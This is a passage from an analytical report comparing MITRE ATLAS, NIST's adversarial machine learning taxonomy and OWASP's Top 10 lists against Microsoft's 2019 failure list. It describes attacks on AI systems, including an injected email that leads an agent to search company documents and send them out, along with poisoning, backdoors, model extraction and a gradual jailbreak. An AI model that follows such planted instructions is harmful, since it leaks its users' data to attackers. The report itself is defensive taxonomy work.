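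In the same announcement, MITRE extended incident sharing to cover problems with fairness, reliability, robustness and safety. Some of these can occur without an attacker, like the unintentional failures in Microsoft's 2019 list. MITRE did not mention that list, and the change applied to the reports it collected, not to the matrix, whose columns still represented an attacker's aims.

### The agent techniques of autumn 2025

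In autumn 2025 MITRE added techniques for attacking agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as email or a company database, to carry out tasks. MITRE developed the techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security products for agents. Zenity counts seven techniques and seven sub-techniques, and describes them as adapted from its own open-source AI Agents Attack Matrix.

Some of them concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents in a database before it answers.

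| Technique | What the attacker does | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants instructions in text that the agent will reuse | Memory; Thread |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes settings that every agent sharing them will follow | None |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | Gets the model to find passwords in stored documents | None |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Takes access keys from the agent's settings | None |
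| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out what the agent can reach and what sets it off | Embedded Knowledge; Tool Definitions; Activation Triggers |
| Data from AI Services | Gets the agent to fetch confidential data | RAG Databases; AI Agent Tools |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets the agent to send data out through its own tools | None |

Suppose a company's agent reads every incoming email and can search the company's documents. An attacker who discovers that emails activate the agent can send one containing hidden instructions. The agent then searches the documents and emails the results to the attacker, who never logs in to the company's network. Each step has an entry in ATLAS. ATLAS classifies the hidden instructions as Triggered, a form of prompt injection that MITRE introduced in the same release but Zenity does not include in its 14.

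MITRE also broadened LLM Plugin Compromise, one of the generative AI entries from its update with Microsoft, and renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation."

Like Microsoft in 2020, Zenity had drawn up its own list of attacks, which MITRE added to a public catalogue with changes. The borrowing is easier to establish in Zenity's case because both sides acknowledged the collaboration and Zenity published a list of the resulting entries.

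### The Secure AI project

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does security research with member companies, organised a larger group of partners in addition to Zenity. It started the Secure AI project in 2024 so that members could help develop ATLAS, and finished the first phase with the April 2026 release. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies in alphabetical order. The list does not include Zenity, but it does include Microsoft, five banks, the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet, and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare.

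Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These figures may include Zenity's 14, since the periods overlap and the two do not separate contributions by company. They also describe ATLAS as having become more of a service, with monthly updates, a searchable graph of its entries and a planned AI agent to answer questions about them. MITRE has since published the agent's code.

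The project also set up a faster way to examine major incidents. In February 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reported on attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human supervision. MITRE and project staff matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and looked for the ones attackers relied on most, because defending against those would do the most good.

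Seven entries in the 2026.07 file date from 28 to 30 January, less than two weeks before that report. One describes an agent that accepts connections from any website because nobody configured it to check where they come from. Others cover escaping an isolated environment and using someone's own agent to control their computer. The seven entries probably came out of the OpenClaw work, although they do not cite it.

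### How an entry gets in, and what its label means

Anyone can propose an addition. In a November 2023 fact sheet, MITRE (2023) invited people to join and report attacks by email, Slack or GitHub, and offered organisations protected or anonymous reporting. Secure AI later built new submission procedures for techniques, mitigations and case studies. MITRE can alter submissions before publishing them, as it did with Zenity's matrix. One new case study in the September 2025 release came from a user's submission.

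The standard of evidence has changed. The contributors to the 2020 matrix said they had vetted its techniques against production systems. By March 2023, MITRE described ATLAS as resting also on "the state of the possible from academic research". Since September 2025 it has labelled each technique according to the strongest evidence for it:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
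- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE labels 42 of the 94 techniques up to AML.T0108 as realized, 47 as demonstrated and five as feasible. These labels address some of the criticism of the 2020 matrix, which did not distinguish attacks by criminals from attacks by researchers. The labels do not measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does, so an analyst still cannot use them to rank risks.

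The labels can also mislead if read only at the technique level. MITRE marks Exfiltration via AI Inference API as realized, but marks two of its three sub-techniques, model inversion and membership inference, as only feasible. Both were in the October 2020 matrix, so either the vetting against production systems was looser than the contributors suggested, or MITRE now requires better evidence.

The labels on the agent entries suggest that they still depend heavily on researchers. Of the 14 entries that Zenity lists, 13 are labeled "demonstrated". MITRE labels the other, sending data out through an agent's tools, "realized", possibly because of a malicious tool that stole its users' emails, which MITRE cites elsewhere in ATLAS.

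### The 2019 list in today's ATLAS

The table compares Microsoft's eleven intentional failures with entries AML.T0000 to AML.T0108 in the 2026.07 file. These entries date from the launch to early 2026.

| Intentional failure (2019) | Closest ATLAS entries | Created | Label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | 13 May 2021 | Realized | Renamed and split |
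| | AML.T0043 Craft Adversarial Data | 13 May 2021 | Realized | |
| Poisoning attack | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | 13 May 2021 | Realized | Split |
| | AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | |
| Model inversion | AML.T0024.001 Invert AI Model | 13 May 2021 | Feasible | Reworded |
| Membership inference | AML.T0024.000 Infer Training Data Membership | 13 May 2021 | Feasible | Reworded |
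| Model stealing | AML.T0024.002 Extract AI Model | 13 May 2021 | Realized | Renamed and split |
| | AML.T0005.001 Train Proxy via Replication | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | |
| Reprogramming | None | | | Missing |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | AML.T0041 Physical Environment Access | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | Renamed and split |
| | AML.T0008.003 Physical Countermeasures | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated | |
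| Malicious provider recovering training data | None | | | Missing |
| Attack on the supply chain | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise | 13 May 2021 | Realized | Reworded; now has six sub-techniques |
| Backdoor | AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | Split |
| | AML.T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | |
| | AML.T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | |
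| Exploiting software dependencies | AML.T0010.001 AI Software | 13 May 2021 | Realized | Split; partial match |
| | AML.T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application | 28 February 2023 | Realized | |

Nine of Microsoft's eleven 2019 concepts have a counterpart in ATLAS, the same nine as in October 2020. Each of the nine has at least one entry dating from the launch, so they reached ATLAS through the matrix. The malicious provider doesn't fit easily because MITRE's entries on recovering training data mostly describe an outsider who queries the model, while Microsoft's entry is about the company that supplied it.

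Less of Microsoft's wording has survived. The entry names no longer use "perturbation", and "extraction" has replaced "stealing". The passages that the 2020 primer copied from Microsoft do not appear in these entries, and the supply chain entry no longer has the grammatical error that the two earlier documents shared. MITRE's text on membership inference mentions "shadow" models, the method of Shokri and colleagues, and omits Microsoft's mistaken example of predicting a patient's procedure. Nobody could tell from the wording alone that the current entries derive partly from Microsoft's list. The evidence for that link is the documented history of the matrix.

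Most of the splits come from the ATT&CK format, which can divide one attack into several steps. Microsoft defined a backdoor as a single failure, while ATLAS separates tampering with the model from later showing it the trigger. A defender could notice either action without the other.

The 2020 matrix listed model stealing twice, and ATLAS still has two entries for it. Parts of their descriptions are still identical. In both, the attacker queries the target model repeatedly and trains a copy on its outputs. Train Proxy via Replication covers attackers who do this to prepare another attack, and Extract AI Model covers those who want the model for its own value.

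Extraction has also taken a new form since the 2019 list, which used a small credit-risk model as its example. An ATLAS entry from March 2026 describes attackers who buy access to leading AI models through resellers, spread their queries over many accounts to avoid detection, and train their own models on the answers. This practice, known as distillation, has become a commercial problem for AI companies.

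Perturbation, the most studied attack of 2019, is still in the catalogue, but MITRE no longer treats it as relevant to every kind of model. MITRE now marks each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. It assigns both evasion entries only to "Predictive AI", meaning systems such as image classifiers and malware detectors, and assigns prompt injection to generative and agentic AI.

The 2020 matrix kept "common corruption", the 2019 term for one of the unintentional failures, but none of ATLAS's five sub-techniques for crafting misleading inputs has that name. The closest is Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes an input by hand and keeps trying until it works.

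### How much of ATLAS is still Microsoft's

Nearly half of the contributors named in 2020 came from Microsoft, and three of the first seven case studies involved its own systems. ATLAS grew to 13 case studies by June 2021, and to 15 by MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), which added a backdoor attack on models in mobile apps and an attack on antivirus software. Not counting any later cases that involved Microsoft, the original three made up more than a fifth of the total in June 2021 and would make up about a tenth of the 33 case studies in September 2025.

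There is no equally exact figure for the techniques, because their entries in the data file list dates and references but no authors. The next best evidence is how MITRE has credited Microsoft. In 2021, Eidson wrote of "MITRE, Microsoft, and 16 other organizations". In November 2023, MITRE put Microsoft's name beside its own in the headline of the generative AI update. In 2025, MITRE named Zenity as its partner for the agent techniques, and in 2026 Microsoft was one of 16 companies in an alphabetical list.

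A quotation changed in a similar way within a month. In the announcement of 6 November 2023, Microsoft's Ram Shankar Siva Kumar said that Microsoft and MITRE had launched the first version of ATLAS in 2020 with the ATLAS community, and that it had since become "the de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals. MITRE's fact sheet of 30 November includes only the second half of that sentence and attributes it to "Microsoft, an ATLAS and Arsenal Collaborator". MITRE may have cut the first half to save space, but a reader of the fact sheet would not learn that Microsoft had helped to create ATLAS.

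The list is alphabetical, so it shows little about how much work each company did, and Microsoft may have done more than most of the other 15. But Microsoft clearly no longer had the position it held in 2020. About a third of the 94 techniques date from the launch, when its influence was strongest, and nearly half were added in 2025, when MITRE was working with a much larger group.

Microsoft's newer contributions are easier to trace because MITRE cites them. The clearest example is AML.T0096, AI Service API, in which an attacker hides commands to a compromised computer in ordinary traffic to an AI service. Its only reference is a Microsoft security blog post from 3 November 2025 about SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI API. MITRE created the entry seven weeks later and labelled it "realized". The jailbreak entry cites Crescendo, a method that Microsoft researchers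 named. The attacker starts with harmless requests and gradually moves towards forbidden ones.

ATLAS also uses Microsoft products in its examples of attacks. MITRE gives SharePoint and OneDrive as examples of data stores that an attacker might use an agent to search, and describes how someone with access to a company's cloud could map it with Microsoft's Azure tools. It also mentions Copilot Studio Hunter, a scanner named after Microsoft's product for building agents, as a way to find publicly exposed agents.

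## The NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy

NIST published the first draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on 30 October 2019, a few weeks before Microsoft's failure list came out. Elham Tabassi of NIST wrote the draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), with four MITRE employees at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre. MITRE staff had therefore classified these attacks a year before MITRE and Microsoft released the Threat Matrix.

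NIST has issued three more versions since then.

| Date | Status | Authors | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2019 | Draft | One from NIST, four from MITRE | Attacks, defences and consequences, with a glossary of 104 entries |
| 8 March 2023 | New draft | Alina Oprea (Northeastern University) and Apostol Vassilev (NIST) | Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks |
| 4 January 2024 | Final | Vassilev, Oprea, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson | A first treatment of generative AI added |
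| March 2025 | Revised edition | The same four, with Xander Davies (UK AI Security Institute) and Maia Hamin (US AI Safety Institute) | Longer treatment of generative AI; a numbered index of attacks |

The first three dates come from the document history on NIST's (2019) web page for the original draft. NIST approved the third version on 2 January 2024, but some people call it the 2023 edition because *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) gives its number as "NIST AI 100-2e2023".

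NIST did not replace the 2019 draft until 2023. It first asked for comments by 16 December 2019, then moved the deadline to 30 January 2020. At the end of 2020, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*, still described the comments as under review. NIST withdrew the draft when the new version appeared, and has since dropped some of the draft's terms. In August 2026, however, the project page, NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still presented the 2019 draft as the taxonomy to use.

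### Why the first draft was probably independent of Microsoft

Microsoft had shown an early version of its list to outside reviewers, so the publication dates alone can't rule out contact with NIST. The contents of the 2019 draft are better evidence.

Tabassi and colleagues say they chose their terms by searching by keyword for papers that surveyed the field, reviewing more than a dozen, and picking out the themes and terms that most authors used. The five surveys they relied on most include one by Biggio and Roli and one by Chakraborty and colleagues. Microsoft's list also cites the Chakraborty survey. The draft doesn't mention Microsoft in its text, references or acknowledgements. The people named in the acknowledgements are a NIST colleague, ten reviewers at MITRE and three academics.

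Microsoft, like Shokri and colleagues before it, defined membership inference as finding out whether a record was in the training data. Tabassi and colleagues instead describe the attacker as testing whether data points "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset". This definition is looser and, strictly, wrong, because a new patient's record can closely resemble the training records without being one of them. The glossary in their report covers both meanings and cites two surveys, including Chakraborty's.

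The draft also has counterparts for only six of the eleven intentional failures on Microsoft's list: perturbation (as evasion), poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing (as extraction) and attacks through physical objects. It lacks reprogramming, backdoors, malicious providers, tampered downloads and bugs in underlying software. All of these except reprogramming concern things that a company gets from someone else. A team working from Microsoft's list would probably have kept at least one of them.

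Tabassi and colleagues grouped extraction, inversion and membership inference as "oracle attacks", because in all three the attacker sends queries and studies the answers. They also separated consequences from attacks, arguing that the damage depends on the defences as well as the attack and may differ from what the attacker intended. Microsoft instead recorded the security property that each attack compromises as a feature of the attack.

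Influence may even have run the other way. The 2020 matrix replaced Microsoft's "perturbation attack" with "evasion attack", the term MITRE staff had used in the NIST draft a year earlier. But Biggio and Roli had used the term before that draft, so it did not necessarily come from MITRE.

### What the Software Engineering Institute asked NIST to change

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which later became a partner in the Threat Matrix, sent NIST a detailed response in January 2020. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos objected that the draft described academic research on algorithms and included too little about systems in use.

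The main example is a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a picture of each one. A company might use it at a door that staff open with a badge and a PIN, to catch anyone slipping in behind them, and the saved pictures help with audits. A pharmacy chain might use the same model to count customers in a queue, where saving pictures violates their privacy, so the chain's rules require staff to turn that feature off.

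Suppose the model often misses people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because an intruder could wear one. In the pharmacy it only makes the count less accurate, even if someone designs a hat to fool the model. SEI concluded that whether there has been a security violation depends on what the organisation has decided to protect, not on the wearer's intentions.

SEI's criticism of NIST also applies to Microsoft's division between intentional and unintentional failures. Under both schemes, the specially designed hat is an attack and an ordinary hat is an accident. An engineer deciding which problem to fix first would learn more from SEI's question than from Microsoft's.

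SEI had three other complaints that matter here:

- The draft left out parts of a working system. An attacker could tamper with the data that a company uses to check a model after release. This could make a good model look bad, so that the company wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model look good. The draft had a label for the first attack but none for the second.
- Many definitions applied only to classification, where a model assigns inputs to categories. The draft defined poisoning as a way to increase misclassification, although attackers can also poison systems that sort unlabelled data into groups.
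- Some words clashed with established security usage. "Technique" meant a type of attack in the draft, whereas in ATT&CK it is a method of reaching a tactical aim. SEI wanted NIST to use the security meaning, which MITRE itself had helped to spread.

The next draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), met some of these requests. It thanks SEI among the organisations that commented, defines poisoning more broadly as an attack during training, and covers several kinds of learning besides classification. The taxonomy no longer has "technique" as a heading. One of its main dimensions is now the attacker's goals and objectives, a term SEI had listed as missing, but SEI meant motives such as money or espionage, while Oprea and Vassilev mean the security property the attacker wants to break.

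The NIST report covers only attacks through a model's public interface and excludes attacks on the platform that runs it, so it does not adopt the wider view of the system. SEI's influence on NIST is still much easier to document than Microsoft's, because NIST acknowledged SEI and some of the changes match SEI's requests.

### One citation of Microsoft in the 2023 draft

Oprea and Vassilev rewrote the taxonomy instead of editing the 2019 text. They said they aimed to unify existing work, and they cite academic papers by Biggio and Roli and by Suciu and colleagues for earlier ways of classifying attacks. Their classification of poisoning follows another academic paper, by Cinà and colleagues, who include Biggio, Roli and Oprea.

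The text of the draft names Microsoft once, when Oprea and Vassilev introduce poisoning and write that "a Microsoft report" found it was considered the most critical vulnerability of machine learning systems in production. The report is *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), which presents Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations. Siva Kumar is its first author, and several of his co-authors also worked on Microsoft's list, its supplements or the Threat Matrix. But Oprea and Vassilev cite the report for a survey result and take no term or category from it. They don't mention the matrix or ATLAS.

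They also make the result sound stronger than it is. The survey can show which attack most worried people at 28 organisations, but not which weakness is most serious in deployed systems generally.

Microsoft's mistakes provide another check, and none of them appears in the 2023 text:

- Microsoft gave the prediction of a patient's main procedure as an example of membership inference. Oprea and Vassilev's example is a medical study of a rare disease, where merely being in the data reveals a diagnosis. They trace the attack to research on genetic data by Homer and colleagues in 2008, eight years before the paper that Microsoft cites.
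- Microsoft wrote that researchers had copied a BigML model "within 10 minutes". Oprea and Vassilev credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first model stealing attacks but give no times or query counts. They add later results, including a proof that even building a model that behaves the same way can be computationally intractable.
- Microsoft adapted its definition of a backdoor from Gu and colleagues. Oprea and Vassilev credit the same researchers with the first such attack, but describe it in their own words and mention similar work from the same time by Chen and colleagues.

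The older sources and the later results suggest that Oprea and Vassilev worked directly from the research, some of which Oprea had co-written, though the absence of the mistakes doesn't prove independence.

One passage may refer to Microsoft's Tay chatbot without naming it. Oprea and Vassilev write that traditional attacks on chatbots overwhelmed them with toxic input to change their behaviour, as happened to Tay.

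### How the 2025 edition sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies each attack by five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2023 draft already used the last four. The system type is either predictive AI, which assigns a label or number to an input, as a spam filter does, or generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images.

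The table applies the scheme to two attacks from Microsoft's 2019 list, using the definitions that Oprea and Vassilev gave in 2023.

| Question | Copying a credit-risk model through its query service | Planting a backdoor in a road-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What type of system is it? | Predictive | Predictive |
| When does the attack happen? | After release | During training, and again when the attacker shows the trigger |
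| What is the goal? | To compromise the privacy of the model | To compromise the integrity of its answers |
| What must the attacker be able to do? | Send queries and read the answers | Alter training data and later inputs |
| What must the attacker know? | Little; knowing the kind of model helps | Everything about the model, if the attacker also trains it |

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box (full knowledge), black-box (almost none) or gray-box (anything in between). Microsoft's list makes a simpler distinction, based on whether the attacker needs inside knowledge. It also separates attacks by whether the attacker exceeds their authorised access. NIST's scheme has no direct equivalent to that distinction, but its list of attacker capabilities gives a defender more detail. In 2023 Oprea and Vassilev distinguished six capabilities, including control of the training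 data, control of the source code and the ability to send queries.

Attackers have three main goals: to make the system unusable (an availability violation), to make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation) or to obtain private information about the data or the model (a privacy compromise). These closely follow the standard security trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which Microsoft also used in 2019. Both organisations took the trio from ordinary computer security, so the similarity is not evidence that NIST borrowed from Microsoft.

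For generative AI, the taxonomy has a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker uses the system's abilities to produce harmful content. Cisco, which employs two of the authors, says the previous edition had already added it. Supply chain attacks form a fifth heading in the index, but they are a way into the system rather than a goal, and an attacker could use a tampered component to pursue any of the four goals. Cisco says the diagrams omit supply chain attacks because they do not violate a specific model.

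The index, new in 2025, gives each attack class an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so that other documents can refer to it. It has 23 numbered classes, 15 for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, with five in both groups. Prompt injection appears under four goals because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, distort its answers, extract private data or produce harmful content. It has the same number under all four, but model poisoning has three numbers, depending on the heading.

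These numbers are worth checking before quoting. In June 2025, a notice appeared on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report about an error on the first page of its index, which is to be corrected in a later revision.

### Microsoft's intentional failures in NIST's terms

The identifiers below come from the 2025 index and omit the prefix "NISTAML".

| Intentional failure (2019) | NIST class | How they compare |
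|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Evasion (.022); black-box evasion (.025) | Same idea, different name |
| Poisoning attack | Data poisoning (.013); clean-label poisoning (.012); targeted poisoning (.024); model poisoning (.011 and .026) | Same word, divided into types |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction (.032) | One part of a broader NIST class |
| Membership inference | Membership inference (.033) | Same name |
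| Model stealing | Model extraction (.031) | Same idea, different name |
| Reprogramming | None | Misuse violations (.04) are closest, but only for generative AI |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | None of its own | The 2023 draft treats it as a type of evasion |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | None | A backdoor that leaks data is similar |
| Attack on the supply chain | Supply chain attacks (.05), with model poisoning (.051) | Same idea |
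| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning (.023); clean-label backdoor (.021) | Same word, different emphasis |
| Exploiting software dependencies | None | The 2023 draft excludes attacks on the platform |

Seven of the eleven failures have a class in the index, and physical attacks fall under evasion, which also covers perturbation attacks. The index omits reprogramming and the malicious provider, the same two failures missing from ATLAS.

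Model inversion shows how one name can cover several attacks. Under data reconstruction, Oprea and Vassilev describe three:

- In reconstruction proper, the attacker recovers actual records from published statistics or from the model.
- In model inversion, the attacker produces a typical example of one of the model's categories. The result resembles the training data but is not a copy of it.
- In attribute inference, the attacker works out one sensitive fact about the people in the data.

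Microsoft's example of faces rebuilt from a name belongs to the second type, though it seems more like the first because each category in a face recogniser is one person, so a typical example of the category is a picture of that person. The steak survey, which Microsoft also took from Fredrikson and colleagues, is closer to the third, since the researchers inferred who had admitted to infidelity. Treating "model inversion" as a synonym for "data reconstruction" therefore overstates what some of these attacks achieve.

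Microsoft and NIST also emphasise different parts of a backdoor attack. In Microsoft's definition, a malicious provider plants hidden behaviour in a model it trains for a customer. In NIST's, the attacker usually contaminates some of the training data and later adds the trigger to an input. In "clean-label" versions, the attacker can't choose the labels on the contaminated examples, which is realistic when someone else does the labelling. Oprea and Vassilev also cover Microsoft's scenario, noting that if a company outsources its training, an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor.

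NIST also has a class that is missing from Microsoft's list, property inference, in which the attacker learns a general fact about the training data, such as the share of records with a certain sensitive attribute. Ateniese and colleagues had published an attack of this kind by 2015. Oprea and Vassilev needed the research literature for this class whether or not they used Microsoft's list, and the same literature contained nearly everything else in the table.

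### Hyrum Anderson's path from the matrix to NIST

Hyrum Anderson worked on both efforts, first as one of the Microsoft contributors to the 2020 Threat Matrix and then as one of the four people who wrote NIST's final edition of January 2024. By March 2025 he and Fordyce were at Cisco, which had bought the AI security company Robust Intelligence. Cisco describes the 2025 revision as joint work by NIST, Robust Intelligence and the UK AI Security Institute.

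Anderson was not an author of Microsoft's 2019 list, so his connection to it is through the matrix. He presumably knew the list, since the matrix's draft primer included parts copied from it. His presence at NIST establishes contact between the frameworks, but not which ideas, if any, he brought with him.

Anderson can't have introduced most of the shared terms as an author in 2024, because they were already in the March 2023 draft, which Oprea and Vassilev wrote without him. That draft included evasion, poisoning, backdoors, reconstruction, membership inference and extraction, as well as the three main goals and the warning that suppliers might deliver poisoned models.

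Some of the later additions do resemble the matrix or ATLAS. The 2025 edition has sections on evasion and poisoning "in the real world" that the 2023 draft lacks, much as the matrix's contributors added case studies. It treats the supply chain as a separate category. Like ATLAS, it also numbers its attacks.

Each of these has another plausible explanation. SEI had asked NIST for a more practical view in 2020, months before the matrix existed. Supply chain attacks had become a common concern, and the 2023 draft already discussed them. Numbered entries are normal in security catalogues, and Cisco says the index is meant to make attacks easier to find and cite.

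The report gives no way to choose between these explanations. Its six authors state that they contributed equally but don't say who wrote what. The acknowledgements thank people at NIST and the two government AI institutes, and everyone who commented on the draft, but name no company. Cisco quotes Anderson saying that taxonomies are useful because they organise knowledge about attacks and make it easier to work together in a fast-moving field. He doesn't mention Microsoft or the matrix.

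## The OWASP lists for machine learning, language model applications and agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of ten risks for people who build and secure software, whereas NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks without ranking them. OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose documents are free to use, and it says almost everyone involved, including its board, is a volunteer.

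OWASP's best-known list covers web applications. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, the 2025 edition draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. The lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, and the names of the risks appear in security questionnaires and audit findings. A risk's name can therefore reach many people who have never read a research paper or MITRE's matrix.

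A few volunteers lead each OWASP project and invite others to contribute. Volunteers had started work on a "Top 5 Machine Learning Risks" by September 2017, two years before Microsoft's failure list, so their interest in the subject clearly did not depend on Microsoft. According to the project's page, the leaders planned to publish a draft each year, collect responses, validate it at a conference and then release the final list.

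### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version of OWASP's current machine learning list, according to OWASP, and Rob van der Veer later joined them as a lead author. The latest text, version 0.3 from 2023, is still a draft. In July 2026, OWASP's project page carried a warning that the list was changing frequently.

The names have changed at least once. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (August 2023) lists the first entry as "Adversarial Attack". In version 0.3 it is "Input Manipulation Attack", an umbrella term that includes adversarial attacks.

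The draft OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 does not explain how its entries were ordered, and mentions no vote or incident data. Each entry has a chart that scores exploitability (how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness), among other things, but the ranking doesn't follow the scores. Data poisoning is second on the list with an exploitability score of 3, the lowest of the ten, while model poisoning is last with a score of 5. The draft also warns that each chart applies only to the sample scenario in its entry. An entry's position is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the attack is.

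The table compares the draft with Microsoft's eleven intentional failures.

| Intentional failure (2019) | OWASP entry (2023 draft) | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | ML01 Input Manipulation Attack | Same idea, different name; "perturbations" appears only in an example |
| Poisoning attack | ML02 Data Poisoning Attack; ML08 Model Skewing; ML10 Model Poisoning | Same word, split into three |
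| Model inversion | ML03 Model Inversion Attack | Same name, different example |
| Membership inference | ML04 Membership Inference Attack | Same name, different definition |
| Model stealing | ML05 Model Theft | Similar name, different method |
| Reprogramming | None | ML10 uses "reprogrammed" for a model whose parameters an attacker has altered, whereas Microsoft's attack leaves the model unchanged |
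| Adversarial example in the physical domain | None of its own | ML01 is closest, but neither of its examples involves a physical object |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | None | |
| Attack on the supply chain | ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | Same idea, extended to software libraries and data |
| Backdoor | ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | Partial match: a tampered model passes its behaviour to another system |
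| Exploiting software dependencies | ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | Partial match: a tampered library, where Microsoft meant an ordinary bug |

Six of the eleven have a clear counterpart and two have a partial one. The remaining OWASP entry, ML09 Output Integrity Attack, has no equivalent in Microsoft's list. In OWASP's example, an attacker changes the diagnoses from a hospital's model before doctors see them, so the model may be working correctly.

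The project's stated scope also included problems without an adversary, such as poor security practices in running machine learning systems. But all ten entries describe attacks, and none of Microsoft's six unintentional failures appears.

OWASP and Microsoft often explain an attack differently even when they use the same name for it. In Microsoft's example of model inversion, the attacker starts with a person's name and reconstructs their face. In OWASP's example, the attacker submits someone's photograph and recovers their name, address or social security number. Face recognition models normally return names, so it is hard to see what the attacker has inverted. OWASP's second example, in which an advertiser disguises bots as human visitors, is closer to evasion.

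The OWASP draft's definition of membership inference is wrong. It describes an attacker who manipulates the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which is closer to poisoning. Membership inference only requires querying a trained model. The draft's prevention advice uses the correct meaning, recommending measures that make it harder to tell whether an example was in the training data.

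OWASP and Microsoft describe different kinds of model theft. In OWASP's entry, the attacker obtains the model's parameters, for instance by reverse engineering the program file, while Microsoft's attacker rebuilds the model from its answers without ever seeing the parameters. A company that followed OWASP's entry and encrypted its files would still be exposed to the attack Microsoft described.

These differences make it unlikely that Bhure and his co-authors worked closely from Microsoft's text. The draft also repeats none of Microsoft's factual errors. It has no citations, its "References" headings are all empty, and the text mentions neither Microsoft nor ATLAS. None of the ten contributors it acknowledges wrote the 2019 list. By the test for borrowing, the matches are shared words without a citation, and the research literature explains them at least as well as Microsoft's text does.

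One author, van der Veer, does have a link to Microsoft's list through the OWASP AI Exchange, which he founded. OWASP dates the project to October 2022, when it was called the "AI security and privacy guide". Its *AI Security References* page includes "Microsoft AI failure modes", presumably the 2019 list, among the overviews of AI threats, beside ATLAS, NIST's 2019 draft and a taxonomy by BIML. The page also includes papers from 2026, so it does not show that van der Veer had read Microsoft's list when he worked on the 2023 draft.

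BIML is another possible source. Its 2020 analysis opens with its own top ten machine learning risks. McGraw's "online system manipulation" resembles Model Skewing, in which an attacker feeds false loan records into a bank's feedback loop so that the model learns from them. The OWASP draft gives BIML no more credit than it gives Microsoft.

### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP's second list covers applications built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP published the first edition in 2023 and the next, labelled 2025, in November 2024. The current edition dates from 3 August 2026. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros as its leaders, and OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it.

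| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Name in 2023 | Nearest intentional failure in the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Prompt Injection | Reprogramming, loosely |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Model inversion and membership inference, in part |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Excessive Agency | None |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Attack on the supply chain |
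| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Training Data Poisoning | Poisoning attack; backdoor |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Model Denial of Service | Model stealing, as one of several consequences |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Overreliance | None |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Not on the list | None |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Not on the list | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Insecure Output Handling | None |

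Until 2026, practitioners voted on the order of the LLM Top 10. For the new edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security testing, explains that one year of data was not meant to override the judgement of people who defend these systems every day.

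The two sources differed most on misinformation, meaning plausible but wrong output that a person or another program then acts on. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh.

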